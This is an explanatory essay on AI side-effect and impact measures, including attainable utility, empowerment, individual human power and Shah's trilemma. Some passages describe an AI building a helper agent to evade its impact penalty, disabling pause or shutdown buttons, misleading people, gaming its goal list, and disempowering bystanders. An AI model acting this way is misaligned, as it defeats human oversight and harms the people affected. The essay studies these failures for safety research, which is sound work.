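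The researchers used a neural network to produce the only auxiliary reward, because random rewards for every state would have been too hard to learn on grids of this size. They collected 100,000 images of the screen while the agent moved at random, then trained the network on them to summarise any image in a single number, which served as the reward. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could maximise this reward. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for another 3.9 million steps.

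The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty. Another agent received a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight grids and trained most agents five times on each set. They tuned the settings on one task and used them for all four, although two tasks needed longer or differently staged training.

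| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty | Crude penalty, relative to the new method |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Build grey patterns (tuned here) | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
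| Build, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The crude penalty did well where the grid was static, because the agent causes almost every change to a static grid. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent with the crude penalty wandered erratically. It was also less likely to move crates, even though it could have put them back.

Turner and colleagues proved that their own penalty is small for changes that are easy to reverse. If an agent can get from one state to another and back in at most $k$ steps each way, then for any goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

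$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.97$, as in SafeLife, and $k = 2$, the difference is at most 1.97, while the largest attainable utility is about 33.

This early test of whether one measure works across related environments gave encouraging but uneven results. The same settings reduced side effects on all four tasks, by between a quarter and nearly three quarters, and worked best on the task used for tuning. The researchers trained a new agent for each task and evaluated it on the grids it had trained on, so only the training method and its settings carried over between tasks. The tasks also shared the same rules and hidden standard of harm, and nobody tested a standard under which the yellow cells mattered and the green ones did not.

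The results give mixed support to the idea that goals are correlated. One arbitrary goal was enough, which fits the idea well. More goals should be a better sample, but agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did poorly, which surprised the researchers. The choice of goal also mattered. When they replaced the trained summary with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly on the others. The penalty strength also had to be set carefully, because at high values of $\lambda$ the agent stopped moving.

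### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong, who came up with the three-buckets example, raised a different objection in a 2020 blog post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. An agent could keep its own abilities constant while building a second agent that becomes powerful in its place.

In his example, a robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents great power. The auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that is reachable only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its attainable utility for the red button is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, and moving one step closer to a teleporter would raise it to 0.81. So far the method works as intended, because a heavy enough penalty on that change makes the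 robot zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest teleporter.

Now suppose the robot can assemble a helper from nearby parts. While building it, the robot stays two moves from a teleporter, so its own attainable utility doesn't change. Once the helper is running, the robot takes only the no-op action, so the penalty is always zero. The helper walks into a teleporter and presses the blue button, and the robot collects the reward. This strategy is worthwhile whenever building the helper is sufficiently quicker than walking.

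Simulating future inaction, or comparing the result with a world where the robot never acted, does not reliably prevent this. The helper can promise to teleport the robot to the red button after exactly the right delay if the robot ever asks. This promise keeps the robot's attainable utility at its old level, even though the robot never asks.

Turner called this the main remaining open problem for impact measures. He thought it came from how the formula represents the agent's power, which researchers might be able to fix, rather than from the difficulty of specifying human values. Another commenter wondered whether the helper's promises would restrict it a good deal, since it must keep the first robot's abilities in balance. Armstrong replied that the restriction would be mild, and later that the helper might need to respect its promises only in its first action.

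Adding the helper's abilities to the penalty would require a definition of a helper. A broad definition would include people, so the agent would be penalized for teaching someone a useful skill. Turner later proposed using the agent's own task as the only auxiliary goal, so that the penalty applies to gaining power to pursue that task. But this penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking a vase that its task doesn't involve.

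### After 2020

No larger test of the original penalty appears to have followed SafeLife. In 2022, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli returned to two of the small gridworlds and graded agents on goals the agents had never seen. Later researchers have mostly used the penalty as one component of a larger design. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks it fourth of five objectives, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task. The order is strict, so the agent can't trade access to its off switch for a lower impact score. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from AI overseers instructed to look for problems such as suspicious code or dishonesty. Overman and Bayati tested this version in software engineering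 and text-based games.

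## How much power an action takes from people

Some researchers measure a person's power, meaning her ability to attain many different goals, instead of the robot's options. They do this to count the harm when a robot locks someone in a room. Their three main formal definitions of power differ mostly in how they treat goals.

### Influence without goals

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent can influence what it later perceives. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their formula as

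$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} \mathbb{I}(A_{1:n};\, O_n).$$

Here $A_{1:n}$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $O_n$ is the observation that follows it, and $\mathbb{I}$ is their *mutual information*, the number of bits learned about one by observing the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. This makes empowerment a *channel capacity*, which engineers use to measure how much data a telephone line can carry. If a person has 8 buttons and each produces a different visible result, her empowerment is 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$. If all the buttons ring the same bell, her empowerment is 0.

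In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani call the measure universal because the same formula applies to money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium. They wanted a general motive that might guide an animal or a robot with no particular task, much as people like to own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open. Other researchers later trained assistants to increase a human's empowerment.

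Because the formula contains no goals, it also counts influence that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can give a person one of two interfaces. She has 4 possible goals and 3 steps in which to act. The first interface has 7 switches that do nothing for any of her goals. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible histories and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the second interface she can attain any one of her goals, at any of the 3 steps, or do nothing. That makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximises her empowerment gives her the first interface.

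### Average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power in terms of goals. They wanted to know whether AI agents would tend to seek it, and proved that in many environments most reward functions do favour keeping options open. Their definition is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr],$$

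where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the agent's attainable utility from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose $\mathcal{D}$ gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can move straight to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can choose among $n$ such states, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$.

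The result depends on the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Turner and colleagues point out that the dead end has the greatest possible POWER if the only goal in the distribution is to be there. The basic definition also assumes that the agent pursues each goal perfectly, which suits a theory of ideal AI agents but not people, who forget things and press the wrong button.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

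*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure of power designed for people, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revised it. Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to treat human power as its own objective, without learning what any particular person wants.

In their model, a goal $g$ is a set of states, such as all the states in which a patient is in the garden. The *goal-attainment capability* of person $h$ in state $s$ is

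$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[C_h^{g}(s')\bigr] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average covers the next states $s'$ that may follow if she pursues $g$, given how the AI and other people behave, and it accounts for her own likely mistakes. The result is the probability that she attains the goal, discounted for delay. If $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and she has a 50% chance of reaching the garden in two steps and otherwise never gets there, her capability is $0.9^2 \times 0.5 = 0.405$.

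*Individual power* combines her capabilities for all the goals in a set $\mathcal{G}_h$:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_h} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

Heitzig and Potham derived this second formula from axioms:

| Axiom | In plain words | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the levels of capability matter, and not which goals they belong to | Every goal gets the same weight |
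| Monotonicity and independence | Making any goal easier raises power, and goals that stay equally easy don't affect a comparison | With neutrality, a sum over goals |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal she cannot attain changes nothing | Such goals add zero to the sum |
| Reliability | Moving capability from a harder goal to an easier one raises power | Reliable goals count more than proportionally |
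| Delay | Slowing all goals equally never reverses a comparison | The form $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta > 1$ because of the reliability axiom |
| Composition | Power in two independent parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

The axioms do not fix $\zeta$, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of power. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. The axioms for capability leave more freedom than those for power, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest formula allowed.

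### Ice cream and eyesight

If a person can attain any one of 8 goals with certainty, and we ignore the discount for delay, her individual power is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If an action removes 4 of the goals, she has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits left, so the action takes 1 bit of power from her.

The three definitions compare as follows, if each goal is a state in which she can remain:

| | Role of goals | Assumed behaviour | 8 options | 4 options |
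|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Empowerment | None | The random mix of actions that conveys the most information | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER | An average over a chosen distribution | Perfect pursuit of each goal | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Individual power | A sum over a chosen set | A model of a fallible person | 3 bits | 2 bits |

None of these numbers depends on what the 4 lost options were. The loss is 1 bit whether they were flavours of ice cream or walking, eating, speaking and seeing. For individual power, this follows directly from the neutrality axiom.

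A defender of the measure can reply that 8 goals are far too few. People need to walk to do many other things, so in a realistic set of goals, losing the ability to walk would remove those too. Suppose the set has 1,024 goals, all attainable with certainty. Removing 4 flavours leaves 1,020 goals and reduces power by about 0.006 bits. If half of all the goals require walking, losing the ability to walk reduces power by 1 bit. The measure still treats every goal equally, but walking counts for more because many goals depend on it.

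This works only if the goals are listed separately. The composition axiom treats goals from independent parts of life as combinations, such as "live by the sea and eat vanilla". With 8 flavours and 128 ways of living there are again 1,024 goals, but removing 4 flavours now removes half of them, a loss of one bit. Removing half of the ways of living produces the same loss. So whether losing ice cream flavours counts as trivial depends on whether the goals are listed separately or as combinations.

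### Why leave out what people want?

Heitzig and Potham regard the lack of information about people's actual goals as an advantage, because goals change and observers cannot reliably infer them from behaviour. An AI that acts on a wrong guess may remove the option someone really wanted. They think an AI can learn more robustly which actions lead to which states, and that statistical data about human goals in general would be enough to draw up the set $\mathcal{G}_h$. Their working hypothesis is that an AI built this way would be both safe and useful.

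In small models, the objective produces some sensible behaviour that nobody programmed in. An AI that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible. An AI that maximises individual power stops at about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

options, where $\beta_h$ describes how reliably the person picks the one she wants. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, it offers about 19. In another model, where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the AI asks for confirmation once before acting.

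The measure still requires some cultural knowledge. To predict whether a person will achieve a goal, the AI needs a model of her habits, the social norms she follows and what she expects of others.

Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that people may not welcome. The AI might mislead people about one another if the truth would make their goals harder to attain. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help permanently. It might also disable a pause button. In a numerical example where the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if it expects her to press it less often than about once in 11 steps. The researchers therefore recommend that the AI only "softly" maximise the measure,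 choosing high-scoring actions more often but not always, in case the formula leaves out an important aspect of power.

### Pain, grief and humiliation

As with relative reachability, an hour of severe pain that takes away none of a patient's options does not change her score, unless one of her listed goals concerns pain.

Adding the goal "spend this hour without pain" helps only partly. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, so the states in which the patient is in pain must also belong to one. If that goal is "spend this hour in pain", neutrality gives it the same weight. Forcing pain on a patient who could have had either outcome then takes 1 bit of power from her, and so does forcing relief on her.

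The metric measures grief by the plans it ends. A widow can no longer attain goals that involved her husband, but the metric would score the loss of a business partner higher if she had more plans with that partner. If staff mock a patient in front of the ward, the metric counts the goals she loses by avoiding the common room afterwards, but not the humiliation she feels if she still goes.

### Options that do harm

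A hospital assistant that unlocks the medicine cabinet for a suicidal patient immediately increases her power by giving her a new option. Heitzig and Potham anticipate such cases by having their AI also consider her future power. It would provide the means of self-harm only if it predicted that she would most probably not use them.

How small the risk must be depends on the list of goals. Take a single patient with $k$ surely attainable goals, count her as having 0 bits if she dies, and set the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty to 1. The AI then tries to keep the average of $2^{-I_h}$ over time as low as possible. Without the new option this quantity is $1/k$. With the option, and a probability $q$ that she dies, it is $(1-q)/(k+1) + q$ from then on. Unlocking the cabinet is an improvement whenever

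$$q < \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

With 4 goals, the AI accepts a risk of death of up to about 6% in exchange for one more option, compared with one in a million with 1,000 goals. The second figure sounds much more reasonable, even though the patient and the medicine are the same in both cases.

### One goal written five ways

An act that removes vanilla from a list of 8 flavours reduces power by $\log_2(8/7) \approx 0.19$ bits. If the list divides vanilla into five barely distinguishable varieties, there are 12 goals, and the same act reduces power by $\log_2(12/7) \approx 0.78$ bits.

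Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list of goals may contain many variations of some goals and few of others, and that somebody could manipulate it. They also consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But then the score depends on how finely the model divides the world into states, as relative reachability did with the patterns of shards. In the 2025 version, they had decided against using single states as goals, partly because the set would not behave well when someone refined the model.

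An AI that can influence the list of goals can raise its score even more easily by changing the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising this kind of power can game the choice of goals, and they say they are working on a remedy.

### Taking power from one person to give it to another

To compare actions that affect several people, Heitzig and Potham combine individual power into

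$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}, \qquad \xi > 0.$$

Moving one bit of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises $P$, and a larger $\xi$ protects those with the least power more. If $\xi = 1$ and two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for taking the other's last bit.

However, two people's gains can outweigh one person's loss of their last bit of power. Suppose three patients have 2 options each. With $\xi = 1$, each contributes 1/2 to the sum, which is 1.5. A lower sum means more power overall. If an AI leaves one patient with a single option and gives the others 5 each, the sum falls to $1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4$, which counts as an improvement. By a corollary that Heitzig and Potham prove, $\xi$ must be about 10 to guarantee that no gains for 1,000 others could outweigh one person's last bit. The axioms allow both values, so someone has to decide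 how far a group may benefit at one person's expense.

An assistant that measures only its user's power can take power from other people without detecting it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in 5-by-5 gridworlds containing a user, a bystander and movable boxes. They compared the bystander's influence over later states with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. Assistants trained to increase the user's empowerment reduced this influence in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistants could do. Some blocked the bystander's way, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did not help the user.

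Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal also reduced the bystander's influence. When assistants were given the added ability to freeze the bystander for three steps, this happened in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for assistants that increased the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the two people's empowerment together. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

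### Tests of the new measure

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version of the measure in one small gridworld. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square she wanted to reach, and only the robot could fetch the key. The robot had no information about which square she wanted, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The measure handles this kind of case best because opening the door adds options and takes nothing from anyone.

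The 2026 version announced a companion paper on estimating the measure in larger worlds and validating it empirically, but that paper does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues published a comparison with empowerment, using 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.58, which means the two rankings ordered about 79% of pairs the same way. Every possible outcome counted as a goal, so the environments had no useless switches, which would have separated the measures further. Neither experiment involved real people.

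Researchers have also used empowerment beyond such small worlds. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach states from which they could carry out many skills, and one agent built a house in the survival game Crafter. These agents increased their own empowerment, though, so the work is little evidence of whether an AI can measure a human's.

### The capability approach

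Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from the *capability approach*, which the economist Amartya Sen developed and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended. It judges how well people's lives are going by what they are really able to do and be, rather than by their income or how satisfied they feel. Sen's standard example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

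Both approaches cover what a person could do as well as what she does. But Sen speaks of capabilities that people have reason to value, and he rejected measuring freedom by counting options. He argued that a choice between three dreadful things gives someone less freedom than a choice between three excellent ones, whereas under the neutrality axiom the two choices give equal freedom.

Nussbaum lists the capabilities that matter under ten headings, including life, bodily health, emotions, practical reason and control over one's environment. Her list covers much of what individual power misses, such as the ability to avoid pointless pain, the ability to grieve, and the social conditions for self-respect and freedom from humiliation. She also denies that more of one capability can make up for falling below the minimum in another. The formula for individual power allows this trade-off, so a person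 who loses the ability to walk, eat, speak and see but gains four flavours of ice cream to choose from has as much power as before.

Sen accepts that people need lists for particular purposes, such as measuring poverty, but opposes one fixed list for every society. He thinks people should choose and weight capabilities through public discussion, and be able to revise those choices as circumstances change. Nussbaum replies that without a list, the approach offers too little guidance about injustice. Some freedoms are trivial and others, such as industry's freedom to pollute, are harmful, so a theory that promotes freedom has to specify which freedoms it covers.

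Critics object that Nussbaum's list reflects the outlook of Western liberals. She answers that it protects people's ability to choose without requiring them to live in a particular way, so a person who has enough to eat may still fast for religious reasons. She also keeps the headings abstract and open to revision, and lets each society work out the details and, within limits, set the minimum levels. Even with her list, then, someone comparing harm in two countries would use the same ten headings for both but might need different thresholds.

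Heitzig and Potham say one reason to avoid such a list is that it is hard to compile. They mention that an AI could replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by its changing estimate of what people want. Eyesight could then count for more than vanilla, but the measure would no longer satisfy the neutrality axiom.

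## Whether a measure can ignore values and still be safe and useful

Reachability, attainable utility and individual power all leave out what people care about, and each gives some grave losses the same score as trivial ones. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a better formula would help. In March 2019, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Shah wrote that an impact measure can hardly have all of these properties at once:

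- *Objectivity:* it does not depend on human values.
- *Safety:* it rules out every catastrophe.
- *Usefulness:* an AI that obeys it can still do useful things.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to combine. A penalty of zero is objective and useful. A penalty based on complete knowledge of what people value could be safe and useful. A prohibitive penalty on every action is objective and safe, at least where doing nothing harms nobody. In Shah's example of this last kind, an agent can earn at most 1 from its task and earns 0 by doing nothing. If every other action carries a penalty of 2, the best it can get by acting is $1 - 2 = -1$, so it never acts.

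### If people had cared more about Go

Shah used the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no information about values can't forbid AlphaGo for people with those values and allow it for us.

Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go while leaving people able to beat it, for example by switching it off. Turner thought human goals don't have the form "never lose even once". Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many goals, and people can recover from lesser harms. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested "never cause an instance of extreme suffering" as a goal that does have this form. Turner doubted that people hold it as an absolute and thought they want as little suffering as possible.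 But suffering is still bad on that view, even if everyone recovers from it, and a measure of lost abilities leaves it out.

Shah believed the claim but wrote, "I certainly haven't proven this claim". When Turner warned against sweeping statements about every possible measure, Shah asked only that anyone who proposes a measure explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

### Turner's list of requirements

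Turner drew up 16 requirements for an impact measure that would be safe even for arbitrarily powerful agents. Several are meant to make the measure work in every domain. It should be *value-agnostic*, meaning that computing it requires no detailed information about human goals. It should also give roughly the same score however one describes the world, and work in any environment a computer could simulate.

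The reason for ignoring values was that people need an impact measure most if their attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure that relies on the same teaching would fail too.

According to Shah, the penalty of 2 on every action meets every requirement except that a measure should rest on a natural, clearly defined concept. Shah therefore wanted to add a requirement that the AI be able to do things. In July 2020 Turner added a note withdrawing the list of requirements as a way to grade impact measures, but the note did not concede Shah's claim. Turner later had doubts about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI, mainly because developers might weaken or drop a burdensome penalty under competitive pressure.

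Krakovna accepted the claim, telling AXRP in 2021 that a measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want. She credited the point to Shah. In her contribution to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, she argues that most physical changes matter to nobody, so in a detailed model of the real world, random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, but it might fail to notice poisonous gas in a room.

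### Two hospitals with the same model

A smaller example than AlphaGo shows the difficulty precisely. Suppose an assistant must permanently delete one of two equally large files to free disk space. At North Hospital, file 1 is a patient's penicillin-allergy note and file 2 is an old canteen menu. At South Hospital, the two files are swapped. The assistant's model has the same three states at both hospitals: both files present, file 1 gone, or file 2 gone. Without discounting, relative reachability gives either deletion the same score of 2/3 at both hospitals, because the assistant can no longer reach the other two states.

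No other formula using the same model would do better:

1. The two hospitals have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and baseline.
2. A measure computed from these alone gives deleting file 1 the same score in both hospitals. The same is true of file 2.
3. Deleting file 1 is more harmful at North, and deleting file 2 is more harmful at South.
4. A measure tracks harm in a hospital only if it gives the more harmful deletion the higher score.
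5. Therefore no measure computed from these alone tracks harm in both hospitals.

The measure is wrong at South if it scores file 1 higher, at North if it scores file 2 higher, and at both if it scores them equally.

Shah's claim also follows for this pair of hospitals if a patient's death counts as a catastrophe. Suppose the assistant may take any action that scores below some limit. If the limit permits deleting file 1, the patient at North may die, and if it permits deleting file 2, the patient at South may die. If it permits neither, the assistant can't do its job. The measure can be both safe and useful here only if a harmless alternative, such as compressing both files, scores lower than deleting either one. The robot that can walk round the vase has such an alternative, which is one reason value-agnostic measures do well in gridworlds.

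### Are real domains ever so alike?

The argument is valid, so a defender of value-agnostic measures has to reject a premise or accept that these measures don't track harm. The first premise is the easiest to attack. The hospitals look identical only because the model leaves out what the files contain and who uses them. Doctors consult the allergy note before prescribing, so a more detailed model would show that deleting it, unlike deleting the menu, which nobody consults, leads to a patient in intensive care. The fault may therefore lie with the model rather than the measure.

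Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a penalty with the same fault. An AI running a chemical plant is rewarded for the production rate and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Some reactions release oxygen and others release something toxic. If the toxic reaction produces less waste for the same output, the AI chooses it. Adjusting the penalty's strength doesn't help, because a strong penalty shuts the plant down and a weak one leaves the risk of a toxic release. A model that predicted what happens when people breathe the waste could distinguish the two reactions.

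But a more detailed model also includes more details that nobody cares about. In the 2019 discussion, Daniel Filan pointed out that any computer doing important work gives off heat and changes people's schedules. Over time, this alters the weather, who meets whom and which children are born. Filan suspected that an impact measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Supplying that description might take as much human input as teaching the AI values, in which case the measure would be unnecessary. Filan called this an impression rather than a belief.

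Real domains also differ from the two hospitals in having a history. People have already arranged them to suit themselves, which is why Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use this fact to define a catastrophe. Their *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI. Their *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected value of a sequence of states unrelated to the designer's preferences, defined as the one with the shortest computer program. In the building game Minecraft, that might be a world of randomly chosen blocks, or one containing nothing but air. An outcome with expected value $V$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic*, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

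$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

In Marklund and colleagues' gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI that reduces the value to 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic because it has destroyed half of what people had gained. Breaking a vase in an otherwise pleasant city would be $\eta$-catastrophic only for a tiny $\eta$. The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value, and they note that this can fail in contrived cases, for example if human activity had been making things worse.

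This gives a reason to be wary of large changes, but it doesn't help the assistant choose which file to keep, since deleting either one changes the present state by one file. The definition also uses the designer's preferences to calculate all three values, so it doesn't provide a value-agnostic way to detect a catastrophe.

### Predicting who will object

A model that includes people can distinguish the two hospitals, and Turner expected attainable utility preservation to benefit from this. If the assistant predicts that staff will switch it off for deleting the allergy note, the deletion greatly changes its attainable utilities and incurs a large penalty. Staff at North would object to losing file 1 and staff at South to losing file 2, so the transition probabilities now differ between the hospitals. One formula can therefore give the harmful deletion the higher score at both.

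Shah replied that if a measure depends substantially on such reactions, it is really a way of learning values. Turner answered that the measure requires no value-learning input. Turner was applying the requirement of objectivity to the formula, which contains no values, while Shah was applying it to the assistant's predictions about the staff, which depend on what the staff value. In Turner's own list, a quantity is value-laden if an agent can't reliably determine it without a lot of complicated information about human goals, and predicting what will make nurses switch off an assistant seems to require that kind of information.

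This protection also works only if someone notices the harm and can react. If nobody connects the patient's death to the missing note, the assistant has no reason to expect a shutdown.

Alternatively, the measure could count what patients can still do. That would distinguish the allergy note from the menu, because a patient who dies can no longer do anything. But it would not help an archive choose between a letter that is precious to a family and one that interests nobody, if losing either would leave everyone able to do almost exactly what they could before.

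### Catching only catastrophes

A measure may not need to rank the loss of two letters, as long as it prevents disasters. *Human values are complicated and fragile*, a post in Turner's series, argues that this is easier than it seems. Its example is an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe, so one tied shoelace ruins everything for it. People are more resilient because they value many things and can create more value later or elsewhere, as long as they still have resources and control over their future. Most human catastrophes would therefore also be disasters for agents with quite different goals, as Turner's idea of objective impact requires.

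One commenter objected that a powerful agent trying to avoid such shared disasters would still have an incentive to take control from humans, which could be about the worst thing for humans that isn't also a disaster for everyone else. Turner replied that the concept was not meant as a target for an agent to optimise. Another commenter observed that catastrophes can differ enormously in how bad they are, since an asteroid strike would at least prevent torture.

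Even a measure that caught every catastrophe would have limited uses. Wei Dai argued in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* that an AI kept only from causing catastrophes couldn't safely do ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it could still cause lesser harms. Such an AI might be worth using only for work that reduces the risk of a larger catastrophe. In a hospital or a bank, almost all the harms to prevent are lesser ones.

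Some useful work also changes the world a great deal. A participant in the exchange between Shah and Turner asked what "low impact" would mean for an AI that helps people negotiate agreements, improve institutions and cope with rapid change. The good outcomes of this work may involve as much change as the terrible ones, so a limit on the amount of change would block both.

### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

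Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim than Shah and presents it as a theorem. Young argues that if what counts as harm is *external* to a specification, the specification cannot capture harm completely, even if it includes information about values.

Let $O$ be the true classification of a case as harmful or harmless, and let $I$ be the information in the specification. The *entropy* $H(O)$ is the average uncertainty about the classification, in bits, before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(O;I)$ is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

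$$\mathbb{I}(O;I) < H(O).$$

Capturing harm perfectly would require the two sides to be equal, which means that $I$ fully determines $O$. But because $O$ is external, it contains information that is not in $I$, so Young concludes that the two sides can't be equal.

The definition of mutual information shows where this goes wrong:

$$\mathbb{I}(O;I) = H(O) - H(O \mid I),$$

where $H(O \mid I)$ is the uncertainty that remains after consulting the specification. If the specification settles every case, nothing remains and the two sides are equal. Suppose half of all proposed prescriptions are harmful, so that $H(O)$ is 1 bit. A program that always classifies them correctly shares 1 bit with the truth. One that is wrong 10% of the time in each direction shares about 0.53 bits.

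A system's specification can match an external classification perfectly. Suppose a hospital committee lists 200 forbidden drug combinations and a prescribing program stores a copy. The committee decides what is forbidden, so the classification is external to the program, yet the program's copy classifies every combination correctly. Harm is much harder to list than forbidden combinations, but Young's proof relies only on harm being external. If "external" instead means that the specification leaves some cases undecided, the strict inequality follows, but only because Young's definition assumes it.

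Young also defines the *semantic entropy* of a word, which measures how widely people's interpretations of it vary. If half of them take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter economic damage, its semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. Young conjectures that no system can guarantee alignment with an ambiguous concept, and argues for this by inferring that if the entropy $H(O)$ is greater than 0, the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(O;I)$ must be less than $H(O)$. A coin toss is a counterexample. Its entropy is 1 bit, and its mutual information with an accurate record of the result is also 1 bit.

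Young proposes the ratio $\mathbb{I}(O;I)/H(O)$ as a safety metric, with higher values meaning better alignment. But mutual information measures only how well one variable predicts another. A program that labels every harmful prescription safe and every safe one harmful would get the top score of 1, because anyone who knows to reverse its answers can recover the truth from them.

Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions. In a later passage on testing the theorem, the inequality appears as $\le$, which holds for any two such variables and so can't show that a complete specification is impossible.

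### The gaps that remain

The proof's failure doesn't make complete specifications likely. Young's example of medical triage shows why agreement is hard. A doctor who can treat either five moderately injured patients or one severely injured patient could minimise total harm or the worst individual harm, and "minimise harm" could mean either. A hospital can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning, but people who prefer the other will still think its rule is wrong.

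*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives another reason for gaps by comparing an AI's reward function to a contract between people. Contracts leave things out because foreseeing every situation and working out what should happen in it takes a lot of effort. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more. *The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise argues that the problem is treating a specification as closed. It does not claim that values are impossible to represent formally.

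Whether a gap in a measure is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. For example, an assistant that can edit only canteen menus doesn't need a rule about allergy notes, because it can't change them.

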